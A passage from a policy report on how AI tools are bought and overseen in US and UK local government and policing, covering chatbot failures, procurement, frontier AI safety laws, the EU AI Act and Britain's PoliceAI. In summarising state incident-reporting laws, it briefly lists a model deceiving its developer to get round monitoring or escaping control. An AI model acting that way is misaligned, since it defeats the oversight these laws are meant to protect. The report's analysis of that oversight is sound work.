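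That was a small item in an overhaul of the city's online services, also called MyCity. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* put spending on the whole project at $100 million so far and concluded that the city had managed the project and its contracts poorly.

In March 2024 the news outlets The Markup and The City reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. For example, according to Wilkins, a technology correspondent, it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shopkeepers they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. In its answer about tips, the chatbot included relevant information but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

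These errors were predictable, unlike the unexpected problems a pilot can reveal. The right answers were in the law, so a city lawyer could have written a hundred test questions in a few days and checked the replies. Whatever testing the city did before launch did not prevent the errors.

Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot and promised to fix it. The City (2024) reported that New York relabelled it "a beta product" and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal advice, but the chatbot kept encouraging illegal behaviour. The warning protected the city more than it protected shopkeepers, who used the site because they didn't know the rules.

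The Markup (2026) reported that city staff later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the questions the chatbot would take. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would scrap it, and by 4 February it was offline, about 22 months after the first reports of unlawful advice. Mamdani cited its cost of around half a million dollars as an example of careless spending. Budget concerns were at least part of the official reason, as they were when Los Angeles police dropped PredPol.

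### Los Angeles schools and a bankrupt vendor

The Los Angeles school district hired the startup AllHere to build "Ed", a chatbot to help students study and guide parents through the school system. The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years, far above the threshold for formal review. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said that AllHere won the contract through legally required bidding and that he had no role in the choice. LA School Report later published details of an invitation to a meeting between district administrators and AllHere five months before the contract vote, but reporters could not confirm that the meeting took place.

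The Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) unveiled its AI chatbot, Ed, in 2024. About three months later, after paying $3 million, it ended its dealings with AllHere, according to Fortune (2026). The payment was half the maximum price of a five-year contract. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024) reported that the company had furloughed "the vast majority" of its staff and that the district had turned Ed off.

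A whistleblower from AllHere had also raised concerns about how the company handled student data. Education Week (2024) added that the district did not seem to have clearly defined the problem Ed was supposed to solve, which would have made it hard to test whether Ed solved it.

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors. If the charges are true, she deceived people who had good reason to study the company's accounts because their own money was at stake, so a school district could easily have missed the same problems. When she was charged, the Los Angeles school district still hoped to salvage the chatbot, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024).

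In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and sources linked the search to the AllHere contract. He spent his last months in the job on paid leave. He denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him with a crime as of June, according to Education Week (2026).

Miami-Dade's schools, like Los Angeles, bought a chatbot from AllHere. The district had paid about $1.6 million of a $1.8 million contract for the chatbot, which worked until the company folded. An official told a school committee that the district could no longer communicate with the chatbot's 3,000 or more users, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. Staff had to remove the chat option from the district's app and throw away the marketing materials. The committee voted to bar AllHere from future contracts.

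All of this could have happened even if the language model had made no mistakes, so even a perfect accuracy test would not have revealed the risk to either district. Paying in smaller instalments would have limited the loss. Police who buy from Axon run little risk of the company disappearing, but a department that relies on a much smaller vendor should consider what happens if support stops.

### Note-taking in British social work

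British social workers increasingly record their conversations with clients and use AI to turn the recordings into notes, a practice that closely parallels drafting police reports with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, published a study of these tools in February 2026. It found 85 local authorities using them for social care, according to the Christian charity CARE (2026).

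Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that the researchers interviewed 39 social workers who had used AI, as well as senior staff who had bought or evaluated the tools. The interviewees worked for 17 authorities in England and Scotland, and the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on their rights to social care.

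The councils tested the tools mostly for efficiency rather than for their effect on people receiving care. The institute called the councils' approach to evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. The hypothetical 20-officer police department also tested mostly for efficiency.

In some cases, the errors put false warnings that a person had thoughts of suicide into official records, according to CARE's summary. Such a warning could affect decisions about that person's care or children for years. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that social workers differed widely over how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them.

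Almost all the social workers interviewed said the tools brought real benefits, and many said they saved time. Their view deserves some weight because they know their own workload. But many police officers in Manchester also thought Draft One saved them time, although the trial there found no clear saving. Social workers may be different, since they often have long conversations to write up. A randomised trial that timed the whole job could settle the question. The study also drew on people who had used the tools, so it may have missed councils that rejected them early, and its 39 interviews cannot give an error rate.

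Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with people. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) argues that this will require robust regulation, testing and guidance. Dozens of councils had already started using the tools by then.

### ChatGPT in Washington State's city halls

Nate Sanford, a reporter for two public broadcasters in Washington State, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of their employees' ChatGPT conversations. The cities handed over thousands of pages, according to Cascade PBS. Most of the published examples come from Everett and Bellingham. RANGE Media describes these cities as the quickest and most thorough to respond, but doesn't describe them as unusually heavy users.

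City employees can start using ChatGPT for free, so there may be no purchase to review and no obvious point at which to test it. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes logs of staff using it for lighthearted social media posts, but also to comment on policy and to summarise court cases and large batches of public comments. Some had it draft replies to residents, and one exchange was about an elderly person in Bellingham who could not afford their utility bills.

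Staff also used ChatGPT to research software for the city and to write the scoring tables for contracts. ChatGPT therefore influenced how cities chose other products, though it had no vendor or contract of its own that would attract attention.

A Bellingham employee allegedly used ChatGPT to favour a particular vendor for a city contract. An expert in procurement fraud told Cascade PBS that the ChatGPT exchanges sounded like a "major red flag" but said he could not reach a legal conclusion without the full facts. The records contained no sign that the employee had a financial motive or a connection to any of the bidders. After the story appeared, the city opened an investigation.

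The logs contain little evidence about the benefits because they record what employees asked for, but not how long the work would otherwise have taken or how carefully anyone checked the answers. State officials had issued guidance on AI for their own staff, while city policies varied. Sanford (2025), in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, found that local governments were still working out what good practice was.

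Seattle does not allow its employees to use ChatGPT, but some did, mainly for emails, presentations and grant applications, according to city logs. The city had also been testing Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, with 500 employees. OPB's *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city's AI chatbot adoption* (March 2026) reported that the mayor had paused plans to extend Copilot to all employees, though the 500 could keep using it. Microsoft includes Copilot at no extra cost in the office software that Seattle and most other local governments already have, so a less cautious city could give it to all its staff without asking the council for money.

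This is better evidence of unsanctioned use than anyone has published about police. It is still incomplete, because the city may have no records to hand over if an employee uses a personal account and tells nobody.

### When an update adds AI

A study of city purchasing by Johnson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University helps explain why AI so often reaches city halls without a review. The researchers approached eight cities, starting with professional contacts, and seven agreed to take part. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees, most of them in technology roles, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They then looked for common themes in the transcripts and checked the interviewees' accounts against the cities' purchasing handbooks, policies and contract templates.

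Researchers who studied seven cities concluded that cities usually acquire AI without a formal tender. The sample is too small to show how common this is nationally, but the examples make the claim plausible. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that did not properly obtain consent to collect people's data, which might have exposed residents' information.

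Vendors also add AI to software that a city already uses. Six of the 19 employees described trouble turning off AI features in systems their cities depended on, and two said vendors had refused to let them opt out of new ones. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI note-taker. Email and payroll systems are harder to replace than a video-call service, so a city can't drop them every time an update adds a chatbot.

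Federal agencies have had similar experiences. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) found that companies sometimes introduced AI where an agency had not specified a need for it.

When city IT staff did review a product, they usually checked whether it was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. In such reviews, staff tend to assume that software does what its programmers intended, which is a poor assumption for a language model. One employee said their team had bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor whether it might give false answers.

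A privacy specialist said her department requested performance figures but did not know what counted as good. Seven of the employees thought monitoring performance should be the vendor's job.

A reviewer's authority mattered as much as expertise. One city's IT director refused to buy from a vendor that called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary", and city policy gave her the power to refuse. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even when vendors failed to meet the city's standards.

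### The GovAI Coalition

In 2023, staff in San José, California, found that vendors were reluctant to answer questions about privacy and data. Colleagues in other governments had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met that November to form what became the GovAI Coalition, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The coalition published free templates in March 2024.

Besides its fact sheet for vendors, the coalition offers a vendor agreement that a government can attach to its contract. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) explains that this agreement contains ten provisions on matters such as performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and audits. The agreement also requires the vendor to keep its fact sheet up to date. It binds vendors that sign it, but the coalition can't force vendors to sign it or members to insist on it.

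By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, or about three people per agency (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). An agency can join without using the documents, and Kuehnert and colleagues put the number of public bodies using the fact sheet at more than 300. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, so even 900 would be around 1%. But as with police agencies, the count understates the reach, because many members are big. When the coalition had 150 agencies, they represented 100 million Americans.

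Vendors have been slower to take part. The coalition hoped to collect 200 fact sheets by March 2025, but Kuehnert and colleagues had only 39 to study that October. Some vendors may give theirs directly to a buyer. By August 2025, governments had contributed more than 50 examples of how they used AI, according to the GovAI Coalition, above its target of 45.

The completed fact sheets are most useful for learning what a product is meant to do. Of the 21 that gave no performance results, 18 did mention a way to measure performance. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public test dataset, so a city could not compare one product with another. The coalition checks the fact sheets mainly for completeness, not accuracy.

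In *The Power of the Collective Purse* (2024), Chinmayi Sharma and Sam Adler of Fordham Law School are more hopeful about governments' combined buying power. They note that state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on purchases in 2019, more than twice the federal total. They compare the coalition to a union, and report that its members had more success getting fact sheets from vendors together than alone. Even Nederland, Colorado, a town of about 1,500 people, ran the coalition's working group on uses of language models.

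The comparison with a union overstates the coalition's power so far. A union's members can stop work together, whereas each government in the coalition signs its own contracts and can buy from a vendor that rejects the terms. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the provisions they liked. Sharma and Adler themselves warn that big technology companies may keep the advantage.

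Shared contracts might give the coalition more leverage. Its members had submitted more than 100 contracts by August 2025, and it has since opened a contract hub with a company called Pavilion. If a big city has negotiated strong audit rights, a small town that joins its contract gets them without hiring a lawyer, but it also inherits any weak terms.

In April 2026 San José's council unanimously approved turning the coalition into an independent non-profit, partly so that it could accept charitable funding. Volunteers had written the first templates, often outside their normal jobs. With its own money, the coalition could commission tests instead of asking vendors to describe theirs. The hypothetical $300,000 test in the earlier example would cost each agency about $333 if 900 agencies split it.

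### How police differ from other public bodies

City halls, schools and social services have the same five oversight jobs as police departments and do some of them slightly better.

| Job | AI-drafted police reports | City halls, schools and social work |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who uses what | No national count | A count of British authorities using AI note-taking; a GovAI registry of products |
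| Testing before use | One randomised trial, in Manchester | Mostly checks of efficiency |
| Keeping records | California agencies must keep the first draft | Washington cities produced ChatGPT conversations on request |
| Collecting incidents | Journalists and volunteers | Journalists; GovAI gives each agency a plan for its own incidents |
| Stopping use | Chiefs, sheriffs and councils; prosecutors can refuse reports | Mayors, councils and school districts |

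The clearest shared weakness is in collecting reports of incidents. The GovAI plan helps a city respond when its chatbot gives false answers, but it does not pool incidents from different cities. The coalition's registry lets members describe their experience with a vendor, and these descriptions could grow into a shared collection if enough members added them.

Secrecy makes police tools harder to check. Anyone could type a question into New York's chatbot and compare the answer with the law. A reporter can't do that with Draft One, because its drafts depend on police recordings. Social work tools are just as closed, with good reason, because the conversations are private. That may be why confidential interviews, rather than public testing, revealed their errors.

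Police also have powers that most city employees lack. A shopkeeper who follows bad advice from a chatbot may have to pay a fine, while a false sentence in a police report can help put someone in jail. Most of the ChatGPT uses in Washington were much less serious than either, and requiring a randomised trial before an employee drafts an Instagram post would be wasteful. Social workers are again more like police, because their records can affect whether a child stays with a parent.

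Police reports get scrutiny in court that most city paperwork never gets. A defence lawyer has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and a judge can ask what the AI wrote, as Commissioner Fenzel did in Arizona. Some social work records reach court, but many support routine decisions about care that no opposing lawyer will examine. A resident who gets a misleading email from the city may give up. Although the stakes are lower in these settings, errors are also less likely to be found.

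Cities also have more vendors to choose from than a police department that already uses Axon's cameras. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine vendor employees, whose companies had between one and 200 people and sold products ranging from chatbots for residents to tools that evaluate bids. A city can more easily drop a small company that refuses to answer questions, but a small company may also stop serving its customers, as AllHere did. Cities have much less choice in everyday office software. For most of them, leaving Microsoft to avoid Copilot would be at least as disruptive as replacing Axon's cameras would be for a police department.

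## Safety rules for AI developers and what they leave to the agencies

None of the towns, school districts or councils described so far trains its own language model. The companies that train these models now face safety laws in three American states and the European Union. A police chief could reasonably assume those laws cover the tools a department buys.

An example shows how much these safety rules cover. Suppose a developer updates the model behind a report-drafting tool, and the new version sometimes credits one person's words to another when people talk over each other. A bystander says "I threw it", and the draft attributes the words to the suspect. Over six weeks, across 300 towns, officers sign 200 reports with this kind of mistake, so most towns have one or none. Thirty people spend at least a night in jail because of it, but nobody is physically hurt.

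### Three state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. California's law was the first of its kind in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The other two laws largely copy it.

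OpenAI is presumably covered. Axon easily passes the revenue test, but a vendor that only writes instructions for another company's model has not trained one. The laws are even less likely to cover the police department. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, New York's law does not regulate deployers as a separate class. In New York and Illinois, a developer must also be a "person", defined as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so even a police department that trained its own very large model would apparently be exempt.

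The model itself may be too small for the laws to cover. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that training the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Draft One began on a version of GPT-4, so its first model was probably outside all three laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even then, a vendor could draft reports with a smaller, cheaper model that falls below the threshold.

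Assume, though, that the model in the test case is big enough. The developer must then report any "critical safety incident". California's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.
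- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The same four appear in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

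The misattributed statements match none of them. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the model did not deceive its developer. It performed the task officers gave it badly, which is hard to describe as a loss of control. A night in jail isn't property damage, and even if all 30 people who went to jail won $1 million each, the total would be 3% of the $1 billion threshold.

The laws differ more in their dates and procedures than in what they cover:

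| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
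| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives New York's date, which replaces a later one in the version the governor first signed. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois's auditors check whether a company follows the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk, so they could find full compliance even if the company's model was misquoting witnesses for police departments in 300 towns.

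Even if the case counted as an incident, the towns might not hear about it. The developer reports to a state office, and all three states exempt the report from public-records law. The public gets an anonymised summary once a year. Officials may share reports with other government bodies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, which could be a police agency, within 24 hours. Misquoting a witness would not normally create such a risk, and none of the three laws otherwise requires the developer to warn the vendor or the departments that use the tool.

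The developer may not know much about an incident either. In her statement on signing New York's bill, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul accepted that an incident report may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge when an unaffiliated company has modified the model. This is realistic, because OpenAI, for example, does not have the body-camera footage and cannot tell what happened at the scene.

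These laws give a small department some help. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report with the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. It must also give people a way to contact the developer. A chief who knew which model the department's software used could look up its intended uses and write to the developer about a fault. But the developer's report would not include the date the vendor switched to the new model, which the department would need to find its own bad reports.

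The sponsors of the three laws were worried about biological weapons and AI that escapes human control, and California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, so it would be unfair to call any of this a failure of the laws. An emergency office that was notified of every error in every police report would also have trouble spotting emergencies. But a council that hears its state "regulates AI safety" should not assume anyone has checked its police department's software.

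Cities also can't easily add their own rules for developers. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, and California's SB 53 overrides local laws on frontier developers adopted after 1 January 2025, according to LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service. A town can presumably still refuse to buy a product or insist on conditions in the contract, since that is purchasing rather than regulation.

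### Europe's duties on police forces

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the organizations that use AI systems as well as those that develop or sell them. A police force that uses a system the Act classes as high-risk must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also report any serious incident it identifies to the vendor and the authorities.

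The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident much more broadly than the American laws do. Besides deaths and major damage, it includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawfully holding someone overnight because of a misattributed statement might qualify, even if nobody was physically hurt. One town's report could then lead a national authority to ask whether the same update had caused trouble elsewhere. But the Act lets police withhold sensitive operational data from their reports, which could make a pattern harder to see.

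All this depends on whether the Act treats report-drafting software as high-risk, and it may well not. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk police uses, which include lie detectors, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, and some kinds of profiling, but it doesn't mention writing reports. A suspect's lawyer could argue that software that attributes statements to speakers is shaping the evidence. The vendor would answer that the software only writes the evidence down and that people judge its reliability. The wording of the list seems to favor the vendor.

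Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so an officer's signature wouldn't change the classification. *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines*, a blog post by the compliance software company Modulos, predicted that commentators would see the guidelines as narrowing how the Act treats police handling of evidence.

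The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classifies software that proposes grades counting towards a final result as high-risk, even though a teacher makes the decision. It exempts software that checks a finished exam paper for grammar and ambiguous wording, because such software only improves work a person has already done. By analogy, a program that tidies up an officer's finished report should be exempt. Draft One would be less likely to qualify, since it writes the narrative before the officer edits it, but it needs an exemption only if its use is on the list of high-risk uses.

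The main duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. According to National Law Review, the affected uses include law enforcement. Legislators postponed the duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A high-risk tool already on the market by then has to comply only once its design changes significantly after that date, although a tool intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A new language model might count as a significant change, in which case the update that caused the misquotations could also bring the tool under the Act. If vendors and regulators decide that a model update is routine maintenance, a police force could use largely unregulated software for nearly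 four more years.

Deployers already have a weaker duty, whatever the level of risk, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026 they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, as far as they could, but the new wording does not require them to guarantee any particular level. A short course on checking drafts would probably be enough. EU data-protection law separately requires police to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, so a European who is misquoted already has a legal basis for demanding a correction.

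The EU's central AI Office would probably not supervise the tool. The office has exclusive authority over an AI system when the same corporate group built both the system and the model it runs on. When the system's vendor and the model's developer are separate companies, as with Axon and OpenAI, national authorities supervise the system. Even under a single European law, someone would have to connect incidents across borders.

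### Federal rules, grants and pre-emption

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it. A federal law enforcement agency would have to take these steps for report-drafting software if it counted as high-impact, but a local police department could use the same product without taking any of them.

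The budget office has no authority over cities and counties, because they do not belong to the federal executive branch. Congress has more power but could not simply order them to follow the same rules. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make local police run background checks on handgun buyers, because it cannot command local officers to carry out a federal programme. An order for every police department to test its AI tools would probably meet the same objection. Congress could instead regulate the companies that sell the tools across state lines, or attach conditions to federal money.

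The Justice Department already requires local agencies to have policies to ensure appropriate and responsible use of face recognition before they spend Byrne JAG money on it. Byrne JAG is the department's main grant programme for local law enforcement. The department does not appear to have a similar condition for AI-drafted reports, although it could ask recipients to keep first drafts and check a random sample against video of the incident.

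Conditions on federal grants would help, but they would miss many purchases. A town that pays for the software itself, or gets it at no extra charge in a camera contract as Kennewick did, has no grant to lose. The Justice Department also can impose only the conditions that Congress has authorised. During President Trump's first term, several federal appeals courts blocked immigration conditions on the same grants because they lacked that authorisation.

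In December 2024 the Justice Department published a report on AI in criminal justice, which President Biden had ordered the year before. As Ezeh and colleagues summarise it, the report advises an agency to first identify the problem it wants to solve and why AI would be better than a solution without it, then arrange oversight, training and ways to reduce the risks. This is good advice, but a department that received a drafting tool as part of a bundle may never have asked what problem it wanted to solve. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and told agencies to review the work done under it. Whatever came of that review, the report only made recommendations, which towns were free to ignore.

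The federal government has put more effort into limiting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a year later California's SB 53 was still in force and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect in January.

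All three states would also let developers meet state incident-reporting requirements by following an equivalent federal rule, if officials designate one. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

If Congress overrode the frontier laws, little would change in the test case, because those laws don't cover the misquotations. Overriding state rules on how police use AI would matter much more, because California's requirement to keep the first draft would let investigators find the errors. Trump's order directed officials to prepare a proposal to Congress on overriding state AI laws, but to leave out laws on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. That exception probably protects California's police-report law, though its wording leaves some room to argue about whether it covers counties and cities.

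### Rules that come with the software

Developers and cloud companies also set rules through their contracts. In May 2024, about a week after Axon launched Draft One, Microsoft changed the terms of its Azure OpenAI Service to bar American police from using it for face recognition. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers from automating high-stakes law enforcement decisions without human review.

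These rules reach a police department through several contracts. OpenAI sets terms for Microsoft's service, Microsoft sets terms for Axon, and Axon sets terms for the department. The department normally signs only the last contract. A rule may not reach the department if the vendor leaves it out of that contract, or puts it in an online document that the town's part-time attorney doesn't read. The vendor also might not pass on later changes.

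Nobody broke the rules in the test case. Officers read and signed all 200 reports, so there was human review, and writing a report is arguably not a decision. Usage policies mostly restrict what customers may do with a model. They do not guarantee that it will do the job well, and software companies usually disclaim any such guarantee in their standard terms.

Compliance is also hard to check from a distance. Microsoft scans the use of its AI services for signs of abuse, but a police report that attributes a quotation to the wrong person would show no such signs. Someone would need Axon's logs to check whether an officer reviewed the draft, and the recording to check whether the quotation was right. Customers who handle sensitive data can ask Microsoft to exclude their material from human review. Police have good reason to ask, because most crime victims would not want a technology company's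 engineers to read about them. No developer appears to have publicly cut off a police vendor for producing inaccurate reports.

Still, companies can act faster than any regulator. If the developer learned about the fault on Monday, it might be able to restore the old version by Tuesday for all 300 towns, including those that had noticed nothing. Getting word to the developer is difficult, though. A sergeant who spots a misquotation has to tell the vendor, which then has to recognise that the fault is in the model rather than the microphone and pass the complaint on through Microsoft.

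A town could ask for a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before changing the model and to tell every customer when any of them reports a serious error. Neither clause requires the town to understand how a language model works. A big city or a state purchasing office would have the best chance of getting these clauses, and smaller departments could then join its contract.

Usage policies are a useful extra safeguard on what police may do with AI, but voters can't remove OpenAI's policy team, and the company can loosen a rule as easily as it can tighten it. A council that wants a lasting restriction should therefore write it into its own rules.

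### What ordinary law would catch

American law already has ways of dealing with police mistakes, which long predate AI. On this view, a false sentence in a report is harmful because somebody relies on it, and courts already have rules on when that reliance is allowed. The frontier laws leave these rules in place. The duties in New York's and Illinois's laws add to existing ones and do not remove anyone's right to sue under other laws.

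The argument is strongest for cases that go to trial. A prosecutor generally can't prove a case by handing the jury a police report. The officer has to testify, and the defence can cross-examine the officer and play the recording. If the bystander says "I threw it" on the recording, that should discredit the report's version. A prosecutor who learns of the mistake has to disclose it.

More than nine in ten American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas rather than trials, and a suspect may plead guilty after seeing a report that contains an apparent confession. Judges also rely on written statements earlier, when they decide whether to issue a warrant or keep someone in custody. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant challenging a warrant over a false statement must show that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth. An officer who skimmed a draft and honestly missed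 the mistake was probably just careless, so the warrant could stand.

A lawsuit would face similar problems. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable for violating someone's constitutional rights only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A town whose policy requires officers to check every draft has a good defence the first time the software misquotes somebody, but a much weaker one if it has received ten complaints and changed nothing. The jailed suspect could also try to sue the vendor or the developer under state law, but product-liability law deals mainly with physical injury and damaged property. New York's RAISE Act gives individuals no new right to sue, and it still lets developers argue that somebody else was responsible.

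The threat of lawsuits could still prevent some errors, though it is weak if hardly anyone can trace an injury back to the software. An insurer that covers hundreds of small towns might ask how they check AI-drafted reports before it renews their policies, and a vendor facing one expensive judgment would have a strong reason to test its next update.

Public-records law helps with that, as the Flock logs and the Washington cities' ChatGPT conversations showed. Someone investigating the misquotations could request signed reports and, in California, perhaps the first drafts. But police can often withhold records of open investigations, and a request to one town produces only that town's records. If 200 bad reports were spread across 300 towns, a reporter who requested records from ten towns would receive about seven of them on average, among thousands of ordinary reports, and could identify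 them only by listening to the recordings.

A statewide public defender's office has a better chance of catching such errors, because it sees cases from many police departments and its lawyers already have a reason to watch the video. Two clients from different towns might, in the same month, deny making statements that appear in their police reports. If their lawyers compared the cases, they could ask the courts to order the vendor to disclose when it changed the model, though some of the other 28 people might already have pleaded guilty by then.

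## National testing or local choice: Britain's PoliceAI and the American proposals

The 300 towns in the test case might never have received the faulty model if one body had tested it first. On 10 June 2026 the British government launched such a body, PoliceAI, for the 43 police forces of England and Wales. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for those forces, hosts PoliceAI, and the Home Office has committed at least £75 million to it over three years.

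Jones, in *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, argued that most police AI products use the same few models, so it would be "pointless" for each force to check them separately. This is the public-good argument for government-funded testing. PoliceAI's budget comes to about £580,000 per force per year. The same total budget divided among America's 17,541 agencies would be about $1,800 each per year.

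### What PoliceAI decides

According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), PoliceAI's laboratory will test commercial and open-source models on British police work, adjust them to improve their accuracy, and give forces a place to try tools before using them on real cases. PoliceAI can also help forces pay for set-up and training.

It will also publish a registry of the AI tools that police use, with each tool's purpose, its risks and what the force has done about them. A research project led by Northumbria University has shown the need for one. Because no list existed, the team spent a year finding out which AI tools police and other criminal justice bodies had. They identified 70, of which 27 were in live use, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026). A member of the team told Statewatch's *England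 and Wales* that about 40% of the tools use generative AI for at least one task.

Chief constables still decide what to use. PoliceAI will not rule on whether using a tool is ethical, and a chief can apparently ignore its test results. It is also somewhat unclear whether forces must complete the registry. Jones said at the launch that all forces would need to, but the factsheet says the government "expects" them to and will act if they don't, without specifying how. Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, concludes that the registry won't be compulsory. It also warns that forces may be able to leave out information under freedom-of-information exemptions for commercial interests and investigations. American police chiefs don't have even an incomplete list of this kind.

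The government's launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, promised independent tests of AI models for accuracy and bias. The National Policing Institute's brief for American police leaders describes these tests as if they were already standard practice, but the government had only promised them. Forces were already using many tools that nobody had tested nationally. The main exception is live facial recognition, which the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested.

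### Six million hours

The government expects PoliceAI to free up six million hours of police time a year by 2028, which it equates to 3,000 extra officers. That is about 50 minutes a week for each of the roughly 145,000 officers in England and Wales. This seems possible, but it is a projection, and the example of the officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, shows how easily people can overestimate the time that AI saves.

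The government's favourite example is a kidnapping case in which AI reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours and the suspect pleaded guilty early. Without the software, detectives might well have watched only the most promising 50 hours, in which case the saving was closer to 50 hours than 797. The software may have helped more by finding evidence they would have missed, which is valuable but doesn't free up an officer.

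Pilots in up to ten forces should produce better figures. They are meant to run during the 2026–27 financial year and help officers sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence. The government plans to extend the tools to all forces in 2027, but in mid-July *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* still described the pilots of evidence summaries as to come. The government therefore set a date for the national roll-out before it had results from the pilots. With 43 forces waiting for the same tools, PoliceAI could randomly choose which forces get them first and compare those forces with the rest, as the Justice Department could have done with body cameras.

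PoliceAI's clearest product so far is a training course of about ten minutes on Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced it in August. In June, the College had not yet chosen the police forces for a separate evaluation of AI tools for digital investigations, which aimed in part to develop measures for later studies of outcomes. The government promised a first version of the registry by the autumn, but PoliceAI does not appear to have announced one by early December. Six months is a short time to build a national laboratory, so it would be unfair to call this a failure, but PoliceAI does not yet provide evidence that national testing works.

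### The football match that never happened

In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. The group relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence report mentioned trouble around a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

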